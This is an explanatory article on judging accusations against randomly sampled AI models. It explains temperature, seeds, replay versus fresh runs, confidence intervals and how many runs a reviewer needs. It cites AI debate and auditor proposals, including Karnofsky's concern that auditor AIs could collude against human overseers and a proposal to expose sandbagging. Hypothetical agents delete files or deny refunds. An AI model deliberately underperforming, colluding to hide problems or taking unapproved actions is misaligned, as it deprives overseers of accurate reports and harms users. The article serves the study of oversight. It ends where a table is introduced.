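# Statistical evidence for accusations against AI systems that behave randomly

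## What can a single run of a randomly sampled AI prove?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually generate text partly at random. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same request, and a model that works with software tools can take different actions on different attempts. Most of this variation is harmless, but it complicates accusations of misbehavior. If a model deletes a user's files on one attempt and does the job properly on the next nineteen, the accuser and the developer can both support their case with genuine records.

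The *accused model* is the AI system that allegedly misbehaved, including its exact version, instructions, tools and sampling settings. A *scenario* is the prompt, files, tools and environment given to the model, and a *run* is one complete attempt at a scenario, from the first prompt to the last action. The *watchdog* is the person or other AI that makes the accusation and may gain if it is upheld. The *reviewer* decides whether to uphold it. Most disputes are about the *misbehaviour rate*, p, which is the probability that a new run in the stated scenario shows the stated behaviour.

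### How a model draws its output

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At every step the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

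Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the *temperature*, a setting outside the network. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often. Software called the decoder draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action on a refund request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes between the rows:

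| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

If denying a refund without looking anything up counts as misbehaviour, the same network with the same scores misbehaves less than once in a thousand calls at temperature 0.5 and about once in thirteen at temperature 2. The rate of misbehaviour therefore can't be determined from an accusation that omits the temperature.

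At temperature 0, the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The toy agent would look up the order every time, and its denials would not appear. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that safety tests built on such deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare harmful outputs. So a developer cannot clear a model that customers use at temperature 1 by showing a clean run at temperature 0.

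The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. For each token, the decoder takes the next number in the sequence, which is between 0 and 1, and uses it to choose the token. In the toy example at temperature 1, a number below 0.637 makes the AI look up the order, and a number above about 0.981 makes it deny the request. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, and so the same tokens if the probabilities are also the same.

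### From one token to a whole run

In a chat, a different token may change only the wording. An *agent* is a model run in a loop, where software reads the model's output as an action, carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. If two runs of an agent differ by a token that changes the action, they receive different information back. All later probabilities then differ too, and the runs may never converge.

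Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this matters. They used 500 software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a standard benchmark in which automated tests decide whether the agent has fixed a real bug. They tested three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2), each in two *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) and at two temperatures, the recommended one and 0. They ran each of the twelve resulting configurations through the benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

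The share of solved tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical passes, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this variation, and in some configurations the spread was larger than with ordinary sampling. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the pass. Runs did diverge later at that setting. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview on the same task typically diverged at the 56th token at temperature 0, compared with the fifth at temperature 1.

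In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, trying to fix a bug in the Django web framework, were identical for 93 tokens. Then one wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code, and the other that it would "check" the source. The first run went straight to a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

That figure of a few percentage points averages over 500 tasks, but an accusation usually concerns one scenario, where results vary more. DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold used for its training, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. So on about 37% of tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures, and a single run could show either. For the stronger Devstral-2 in the other scaffold, the figure is 27%.

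Bjarnason and colleagues counted solved tasks, and the models they tested are well behind the best of late 2026. The size of the effect may be different for misdeeds by newer models, but the mechanism should be the same, since a misdeed is also something an agent does or fails to do during a run.

### Paying an AI to expose another

The accuser can be another AI, an idea that goes back at least to *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). They proposed training two AI systems against each other in a game where both make short statements and a person decides which of them told the most useful truth. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's falsehoods. The scheme assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

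Holden Karnofsky described a related idea, "AI checks and balances", in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on the blog Cold Takes. One system does the work and earns reward for answers that people rate highly. The other is an auditor, which makes randomised checks and earns reward for compelling arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading. Karnofsky also warned that the systems might coordinate against their human overseers, with auditors keeping quiet about the worst problems. Or their arguments might become too hard for a person to evaluate, just as an eight-year-old would struggle to judge one adult's accusation that another is lying.

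The forum post *A Solution to Sandbagging and other Self-Provable Misalignment*, from April 2025, narrows the auditor's job further and credits Eli Tyre with the inspiration. An adversarial copy of the AI acts as a "detective" and is rewarded according to how much evidence of misalignment it can prove to human evaluators. The post's main example is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly at a task. The detective is as capable as the original AI, so it exposes the sandbagging by doing the task itself. A commenter soon pointed out that the method resembles debate.

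That proof is weaker than it looks when the model is randomly sampled. A sincere model that solves a task half the time can also fail it once while its copy succeeds, and the coding results above suggest that such tasks are common.

One answer to the eight-year-old's problem is to require the watchdog to supply a demonstration, with the scenario and settings, that the reviewer can rerun. This is a real improvement because it replaces a contest of persuasion with an experiment. But it raises a difficulty that Irving and colleagues noted in 2018, when they considered debates about simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable. Fixing the random seed as part of the question removes that freedom in theory, though they doubted that realistic systems could learn to play the resulting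 game. Alternatively, an opponent could respond with another equally plausible sample that points the other way, but a dishonest opponent could do the same when the first sample was representative. Irving and colleagues left the problem open.

### Existence, rate and comparison

What a single run can prove depends on what the watchdog claims, and accusations are often vague. For example, "This model deletes files without permission" could mean any of three things.

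An *existence* accusation is the claim that the accused model can misbehave in a particular way in the stated scenario. One authentic run proves it, because the run could not have happened if its probability were zero. The reviewer still has to check that the record came from the accused model under the stated conditions and that the behaviour counts as misbehaviour, but no further runs are necessary.

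Sometimes it is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. If a developer has promised that an agent cannot send money without approval, one unapproved payment refutes the promise. In general, though, showing that a behaviour is possible proves less than it seems to. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so we know without running the model that every possible output has a positive probability under unrestricted sampling. (Many decoders cut off the least likely tokens, which makes some outputs impossible.) An observed run is informative because somebody actually came across the behaviour, and it is less informative the more attempts that took.

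A *rate* accusation holds that the model does something at least a certain fraction of the time, say in 5% of runs. One run showing the behavior tells us almost nothing about the rate. Even if nobody selected that run from a larger set, the standard 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to include the true rate in 95% of repeated studies, is 2.5% to 100%. If the watchdog did select it, perhaps from thousands of clean runs that it never mentioned, even that wide range is invalid.

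A *comparison* accusation is a claim that the model does this more often than another model, such as its predecessor or a competitor's product. It requires even more evidence because it involves two unknown rates. A bad run of one model and a clean run of another don't prove that the first misbehaves more often, since two copies of a single model that misbehaves half the time will produce the same result, in the same order, a quarter of the time. At the typical variability in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points between two agents took about nine passes through the 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs, for each agent. Detecting a difference of one point took 36 passes, or 18,000 runs, for each.

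### Replays and fresh runs

When a reviewer "reruns" a demonstration, two quite different things may be going on.

In a *replay*, a reviewer reruns the AI with the original seed and tries to reproduce the original run token for token. If the replay succeeds, the reviewer has good reason to think the record is authentic, which matters because a watchdog with a stake in the outcome might fabricate one. But a successful replay provides no information about how often the AI behaves this way, because it reuses the same random numbers and so produces the same run. If a reviewer replays one seed ten times and sees a deletion each time, the ten replays still count as one observed deletion.

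A *fresh run* uses new randomness that is generated after the watchdog has fixed the accusation and that the watchdog does not help choose. Only fresh runs provide evidence about how often the accused model misbehaves.

The trap for the reviewer is to expect a fresh run to behave like a replay. Suppose the watchdog's charge is true, and the accused model deletes files in 5% of runs. The reviewer makes ten fresh runs and every one of them is clean. Each run had a 95% chance of coming out clean, and if the runs are independent the chances multiply:

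0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So a reviewer who makes ten fresh runs and dismisses the accusation if none of them shows the behavior will dismiss a true accusation about 60% of the time. Calling this a "failure to reproduce" would be a mistake, because finding nothing was the most likely result even if the accusation was true.

Ten clean runs are evidence against a high claimed rate of deletion. If the watchdog had claimed that the model deletes files a quarter of the time, the chance of ten clean runs would be below 6% (0.75^10). They are almost no evidence against a claimed rate of 1%, because the chance would then be about 90% (0.99^10). They also don't weaken the existence accusation, because no number of clean runs can refute an authentic run in which the model deleted files.

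### Why an exact replay can fail

Suppose now that the watchdog also hands over the seed, the reviewer attempts a true replay, and the model behaves impeccably. It would often be wrong to conclude that the watchdog made the record up.

In principle, a replay must reproduce the original run, and Hydari and Iqbal explain why. Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights, the same text so far, the same decoder and the same position in the random sequence, and the network's arithmetic comes out identically in both. Then both compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. Their texts remain identical, so the same thing happens at every later step. Hydari and Iqbal provide code that demonstrates this with two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor.

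Several of these conditions can fail for a working agent. The most obvious problem is that a seed does not control anything outside the model, such as a web page, a database or the clock. If the agent reads a different search result, its input differs from then on. The remedy is to record what every tool returns in the original run and feed those recordings back in during the replay.

A model's answers can also vary because of how computers do arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. Services that host models process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identified changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models give varying answers to identical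 requests. Batch size changes with the load on the server, so one customer's output can depend on other customers' requests.

The discrepancies are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. At one point where two answers to the same question diverged, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one answer, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other. With the common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across the twelve set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by some 9,000 tokens. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers.

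Seeded sampling has a similar problem. In the toy example, a random number just below 0.637 leads the AI to look up the order. If rounding moves the boundary slightly below that number, the AI escalates the case instead. Such a near miss is improbable on any single draw, but a long run contains many thousands of draws, and one near miss is enough to make a repeat run diverge. Microsoft warns customers of its own hosted service that longer responses are generally less reproducible, even with the seed set.

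The companies that sell access to models have never promised exact replay. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to customers who fix the seed and keep every other setting the same. In an older guide, now archived, OpenAI promised only its best effort and said it might change its servers' numerical configuration a few times a year. OpenAI may be withdrawing even this limited control. Users in a thread on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, report that one of the company's interfaces marks the seed as deprecated and that a newer one lacks it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature that customers set.

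Someone who controls the servers can make replay much more reliable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, whose calculations do not depend on the batch. It accepts a seed for each request and gives repeatable output even at temperatures above zero, but runs about 34% slower on average. A developer, or anyone with a copy of an open model, can therefore offer a reviewer an exact replay. If the original run used such a system and every tool response was saved, a replay that comes out differently is serious evidence against the watchdog's record. On an ordinary hosted service, a different result is a poor reason to suspect fraud, and the reviewer has to treat the replay as close to a fresh run.

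## How is a misbehaviour rate estimated from repeated runs?

Suppose a reviewer makes 20 fresh runs of the scenario named in an accusation, and the accused model deletes files in three of them. The obvious estimate of the misbehaviour rate is 3/20, or 15%. Estimating how far the true rate might be from 15% is harder. Statisticians have several standard formulas for this, and the results differ most when there are few runs or the rate is close to zero, as is the case for most accusations.

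### The binomial model

Let n be the number of runs and k the number that count as misbehaviour according to the *judge*, meaning the person, program or model that labels each run. If the misbehaviour rate is p, the probability of exactly k misbehaving runs is

P(k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the binomial distribution. The estimate p̂ = k/n is correct on average, but a single sample can be well off. A model that misbehaves in exactly 15% of runs produces three misbehaving runs in 20 only about 24% of the time. It produces none about 4% of the time, and six or more about 7% of the time.

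The formula assumes that every run gets a yes-or-no label and that the reviewer fixed n without looking at the results. It also assumes that p is the same in every run, so the model version, instructions, tools and sampling settings must stay the same throughout. Finally, it assumes that the runs are independent. A reviewer can accidentally violate this assumption, for example by reusing a seed or forgetting to restore files that the model deleted in the previous run. If the accusation concerns a set of scenarios, the binomial model still works as long as each run starts by drawing a scenario at random from the set, and p is then the average rate. The intervals below don't allow for correlated or mislabelled runs.

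Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply this model to language models in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They hold one prompt fixed, sample many responses, and have a classifier or a human moderator label each one harmful or harmless. In their example, the same model and prompt gave no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

### Four intervals for the same 20 runs

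A method's *coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which its interval contains the true rate. Methods labelled "95%" can have quite different coverage.

The textbook formula is the normal or *Wald* interval:

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how far p̂ typically lies from the true rate. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal curve. With three misbehaving runs in 20, the standard error is 8 percentage points and the interval is about −1% to 31%. A negative rate is impossible, so the approximation is poor here. The Wald method guarantees 95% coverage only in the limit, as the number of runs grows without bound and the true rate stays fixed.

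The *Wilson* interval dates from 1927. The Wald formula computes the standard error from the estimate, which is itself uncertain. Wilson's method goes through every candidate rate p, computes the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed share is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

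For 3 misbehaving runs in 20, the interval is 5% to 36%. Its centre is about 21%, the rate the reviewer would get by adding two misbehaving and two clean runs to the sample. The limits never go below 0% or above 100%. Coverage is close to 95% for most true rates, but the method does not guarantee 95% for every rate.

The *Clopper-Pearson* interval uses the binomial distribution itself. The lower limit p_L is the rate at which k or more misbehaving runs would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit p_U is the rate at which k or fewer would:

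Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) p_L^i (1 − p_L)^(n − i) = 0.025

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p_U^i (1 − p_U)^(n − i) = 0.025

If k is 0, the lower limit is 0%, and if k is n, the upper limit is 100%. Standard software solves the equations and gives an interval of 3% to 38% for 3 in 20. If the binomial assumptions hold, coverage is at least 95% for every n and every true rate. This guarantee makes the interval wider, and coverage is often well above 95%.

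A Bayesian reviewer starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the reviewer believed about p before the runs, and updates it with the results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely. After k misbehaving runs in n, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The beta distribution is a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The middle 95% of the posterior is a 95% *credible interval*. For 3 in 20, it runs from 5% to 36%, almost the same as Wilson's interval, but it has a different meaning. If the prior and the binomial model are right, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside the credible interval. Its coverage is 95% on average over the rates that the prior describes, but is not guaranteed to be 95% for any particular rate.

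| Method | 3 in 20 | 30 in 200 | 0 in 20 | 1 in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1% to 31% | 10% to 20% | 0% to 0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 5% to 36% | 11% to 21% | 0% to 16% | 21% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3% to 38% | 10% to 21% | 0% to 17% | 2.5% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 5% to 36% | 11% to 21% | 0.1% to 16% | 16% to 99% |

With 30 misbehaving runs in 200, the estimate is still 15%, but the width of the Wilson interval shrinks from 31 percentage points to 10. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of n, so ten times as many runs make the interval about three times narrower. If the watchdog claims a rate of at least 10%, the 20 runs don't settle whether the claim is true. The 200 runs narrowly support it, since all four lower limits are just above 10%. The choice of formula makes little difference in that column but a large difference in the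 last two.

### Why the textbook interval fails

If all 20 runs are clean, the estimated rate is zero and so is its estimated standard error, which makes the Wald interval 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that the model never misbehaves. But when the true rate is 5%, about 36% of 20-run samples contain no misbehaviour (0.95^20), and the Wald interval misses the true rate in all of them. It also misses in a few samples with unusually many misbehaving runs, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

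Collecting more runs does not reliably solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that coverage for a true rate of 0.5% rises to 94.5% at 591 runs, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop is abrupt because k is a whole number. One misbehaving run in 591 gives an interval that extends just past 0.5%, while one in 592 gives an interval that stops just short of it. About 15% of samples contain exactly one misbehaving run, and at 592 runs all of their intervals exclude the true rate.

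When AI researchers report any uncertainty, they still widely use the Wald interval. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

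At 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also covered it too rarely in small samples. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated coverage even in the smallest samples. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some models' Wald error bars had zero width and others extended past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which take a few lines of code and perform no worse in large samples. They deliberately do not name a sample size above which the Wald interval becomes safe.

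The drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The misbehaviour rates in dispute are usually near zero, where the Wald interval performs worst. If the true rate is 1%, about 37% of 100-run samples contain no misbehaviour, so coverage can't be higher than 63%. The case against the Wald interval is therefore stronger for accusations than for the simulated benchmark scores.

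### Wilson or Clopper-Pearson?

Statisticians disagree about what should replace it. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", since they consider coverage that is too high a defect, much like coverage that is too low. For 40 runs or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian and uses a prior that puts extra weight on rates near 0% and 100%. For 3 misbehaviours in 20 runs, the Jeffreys interval is 4% to 35%.

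Several statisticians objected in comments published in the same journal issue. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta asked whether readers wouldn't rather hire a fortune teller who does better than expected than one who falls short of the advertised accuracy. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" The critics also pointed to more elaborate methods that keep the guarantee with shorter intervals. Corcoran and Mehta compared two of these with the Jeffreys interval at 25 runs and found that the Jeffreys interval was at most 2.5 percentage points shorter.

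For accusations, the critics have the better argument, because when the true rate is very low, Wilson's lower limit is too often above it, which overstates the evidence against the accused system. If one run in 20 misbehaves, Wilson's lower limit is 0.9%, and the Clopper-Pearson limit is 0.13%. Suppose the true rate is 0.88%. About 16% of 20-run samples will contain at least one misbehaving run, and in all of them Wilson's lower limit will be above the true rate. A reviewer who relies on the "95%" label would expect this error about 2.5% of the time. Brown and colleagues knew of this dip in coverage near zero and offered a modified Wilson interval that reduces the lower limit when few runs misbehave.

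The last column of the table shows a more extreme case. After a single misbehaving run, Wilson's lower limit is 21%, which excludes a rate of 20% even though a model with that rate would misbehave on its only run one time in five. Wilson's interval summarises a model's misbehaviour rate well over a reasonable number of runs. If a verdict depends on the lower limit, Clopper-Pearson is safer, though it requires some extra runs.

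### When every run gives the same answer

Suppose that all n runs are clean. The lower limit is zero, so the reviewer only needs an upper bound and can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. The bound is the rate at which n clean runs in a row would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p for small p, the bound is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read reports of operations without complications. For 20 clean runs, the exact bound is 14% and the shortcut gives 15%. The bound falls to about 3% for 100 clean runs and about 0.3% for 1,000.

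Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

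A developer's statement that a model "never misbehaved in testing" means little without the number of runs. After ten runs with no misbehaviour, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the misbehaviour rate is still 26%.

Suppose the reviewer makes one fresh run and the model misbehaves. The probability of this result is p, so any rate below 5% would produce it less than one time in 20. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore 5%. (The Clopper-Pearson interval in the table starts at 2.5% because it is two-sided, with 2.5% error allowed on each side.) If the model misbehaves in two runs out of two, the bound rises to 22%, and with three out of three it rises to 37%.

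A single run can give the reviewer some evidence about the rate. If a developer says its model deletes files once in a thousand runs, and the model deletes files on the reviewer's first attempt, either a one-in-a-thousand event has happened or the developer's figure is wrong. This reasoning works only because nobody selected the run, so the 5% bound does not apply to the recording the watchdog submitted with its accusation.

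Ordinary sampling gives a poor lower bound on the rate of very rare behaviour. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the Clopper-Pearson lower limit stays at zero until a harmful response appears, which can take an enormous number of samples. They therefore developed a method that searches for harmful responses directly.

### What a 95% interval does not mean

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often, over many studies, the method produces an interval that contains the true rate. It is not the probability that the true rate lies in a particular interval, such as 5% to 36%, because other evidence can show clearly that this interval is one of the misses. Suppose 10,000 earlier runs of the same model in the same scenario had produced 50 cases of misbehaviour, a rate of 0.5%. If 20 new runs then included three bad ones, it would be foolish to be 95% sure that the rate is above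 5%. Either the new sample is a fluke or something about the model or the scenario has changed.

The interval also doesn't apply to other scenarios, and it doesn't predict the share of misbehaving runs in the next 20. A claimed rate isn't confirmed just because it falls inside the interval. For example, three misbehaving runs in 20 are compatible with both the 30% rate the watchdog alleges and the 6% the developer admits to.

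A reviewer who wants a probability for the case at hand needs a Bayesian calculation, which is particularly convenient for comparison accusations. Suppose the accused model misbehaves in 3 of 20 runs and its predecessor in 0 of 20. With uniform priors for both, the probability that the accused model has the higher rate is about 95%. Fisher's exact test, the usual non-Bayesian tool, gives a more cautious result. If the two models had the same rate, all three bad runs would come from the accused model about 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on Fisher's test are too wide in small samples, and they recommend the Bayesian method for comparisons.

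### When should earlier evidence count?

The uniform prior puts half of its probability on misbehaviour rates above 50%, although it seems neutral. Few people would think such high rates that likely for a commercial AI system before seeing any runs. If there is only one run and it shows misbehaviour, the posterior mean is 67%, and the prior has twice as much weight in that average as the run.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much a better prior can change the answer. Their example is a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the risk at 1.8%. But doctors knew the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with that average and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk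 was below 0.75%. This prior carries about as much weight as data from 28 patients. After the 167 patients, the 95% upper bound was 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

They also found that the priors statisticians call "noninformative" give very different results when there are no events. In the same example, the upper bound ranged from almost zero to 1.8% depending on which of these priors they used. So a reviewer can't avoid the choice of prior by using a default, at least when there is this little data.

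Deliberately cautious estimates can also mislead. In an experimental screening programme, a newborn girl tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the mean of a posterior based on all the available information gave 5.3%. The same problem arises when an automatic detector that has never raised a false alarm in thousands of clean runs flags a new one. If a reviewer uses the upper bound as the false-alarm rate, the flag looks like weaker evidence than it is.

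In a dispute, each side may propose the prior that suits it. Even a prior chosen in good faith can influence the estimate too much. Suppose the previous version of the accused model misbehaved in 10 of 1,000 runs of the same scenario. The reviewer expects the new version to be similar but not identical, and so gives the old record the weight of only 100 runs, which makes the prior Beta(1, 99). After three misbehaving runs in 20, the posterior average is 3.3% and the 95% credible interval is 0.9% to 7.2%. With a uniform prior, the interval was 5% to 36%.

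The first answer is better if the old record is still relevant, but we have reason to doubt that it is. Under the reviewer's prior, three or more misbehaving runs in 20 should occur only about 0.4% of the time. Such an unlikely result suggests that the new version behaves differently, and if it does, the old runs should count for much less.

The Bayesian estimate is preferable when the prior rests on records of a closely similar system in the same scenario, neither side selected those records, and the reviewer wrote down the prior before seeing the new runs. It is most valuable when the runs are few or show no misbehaviour, because the prior then changes the result most. For the same reason, the reviewer should also publish the Clopper-Pearson interval, so that someone who rejects the prior can still use the data.

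## How many runs should a reviewer require?

The reviewer has to choose the number of runs before starting them. The right number can be anywhere from about 20 to many thousands, depending on what the watchdog claims, which misbehaviour rates the reviewer wants to tell apart, and how harmful it would be to uphold a false accusation or dismiss a true one. In one common case, 52 fresh runs are enough to decide whether a model misbehaves in about 1% of runs or about 10%.

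### Seeing the behaviour at least once

At the very least, the reviewer should have a good chance of seeing the behaviour if the claimed rate is true. Setting the probability of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which the reviewer rounds up to a whole number. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives the number of runs for a 99% chance.

| Misbehaviour rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one case | Runs for a 99% chance |
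|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability p per run, a reviewer needs roughly 3/p runs, by the rule of three. Using 1/p runs gives only about a 63% chance: a one-in-a-hundred behaviour occurs once per 100 runs on average, but 37% of the time it won't appear in 100 runs at all. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 92,000 prompts. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, estimates roughly 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance.

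These numbers of runs suit a reviewer who distrusts the watchdog's recording and wants to see the behaviour independently, but they aren't enough to verify an accusation about how often it occurs. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has a 25% chance of misbehaving at least once in 29 runs, so a reviewer who took one case as proof of a 10% rate would often be wrong.

### Telling 1% from 10%

To judge a rate accusation, the reviewer needs two rates. The accusation should fail if the true rate is at or below the *tolerated rate* and succeed if it is at or above the *alarming rate*. The *false-accusation risk* is the probability of upholding the accusation when the true rate is at or below the tolerated rate. The test's *power* is the probability of upholding it when the true rate equals the alarming rate.

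Suppose the tolerated rate is 1% and the alarming rate is 10%. The reviewer makes 52 fresh runs and upholds the accusation if at least three of them misbehave. The binomial formula gives the chance of each result:

| Misbehaving runs out of 52 | If the true rate is 1% | If the true rate is 10% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3% | 0.4% | Dismiss |
| 1 | 31.1% | 2.4% | Dismiss |
| 2 | 8.0% | 6.8% | Dismiss |
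| 3 | 1.4% | 12.7% | Uphold |
| 4 or more | 0.2% | 77.7% | Uphold |

The risk of a false accusation is about 1.5%, and it is lower when the true rate is below 1%. The power is about 90%.

To find this design, the reviewer finds the smallest number of runs that gives 90% power at each threshold. If one misbehaving run is enough to uphold the accusation, 22 runs are needed, but the false-accusation risk is 20%. A threshold of two requires 38 runs and has a risk of 5.5%, just above the customary limit of 5%. A threshold of three requires 52 runs and brings the risk well under the limit. A reviewer who accepts 80% power can use 29 runs and a threshold of two, with a false-accusation risk of 3.4%.

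Either verdict leaves the rate of misbehavior uncertain. If three of the 52 runs misbehave, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.2% to 16%, so the reviewer can conclude that the rate is above the tolerated 1%, but not that it is 10%. If two runs misbehave, the accusation fails, but the rate may still be well above 1%. Even if none do, the 95% upper bound is 5.6%.

When the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, the verdict depends partly on chance. The reviewer would uphold the accusation about 20% of the time at a true rate of 3% and about 49% of the time at 5%. This is acceptable only if the reviewer doesn't much mind which verdict such a model receives. If a 5% rate would be alarming, the reviewer should set the alarming rate at 5% and make more runs.

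### Which mistake is worse?

The 5% limit and the 90% power are conventions, and the reviewer can do better by considering the harm each mistake would cause. Upholding a false accusation may force a developer to withdraw a useful model, and it rewards the watchdog for making the accusation. Dismissing a true accusation leaves users exposed to the behaviour.

With the number of runs fixed at 52, the reviewer can change only the threshold. Lowering it from three to two changes the verdict only when exactly two runs misbehave. According to the table, that happens 8.0% of the time at the tolerated rate, where the change creates an error, and 6.8% of the time at the alarming rate, where it prevents one. Raising the threshold to four changes the verdict only when exactly three runs misbehave. That happens 1.4% of the time at the tolerated rate, where the change prevents an error, and 12.7% of the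 time at the alarming rate, where it creates one.

Suppose the reviewer expects half of all accused models to have the tolerated rate and half the alarming rate. The best threshold for upholding an accusation is three if a false accusation is between about 0.85 and nine times as bad as a missed one. The best threshold is two below that range and four above it.

The best threshold can be higher if most accusations are false, as they might be when a watchdog gains from making many. If only one in ten is true, a threshold of three misbehaving runs is best for a reviewer who considers a false accusation at least about a tenth as bad as a missed one, but no worse. A reviewer who considers false accusations clearly worse should require four misbehaving runs, or do more runs in total so that both errors become rarer.

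### When the two rates are close

The choice of rates affects the number of runs far more than the choice of threshold does. The designs in this table all have a tolerated rate of 1%, a false-accusation risk of at most 5% and at least 90% power:

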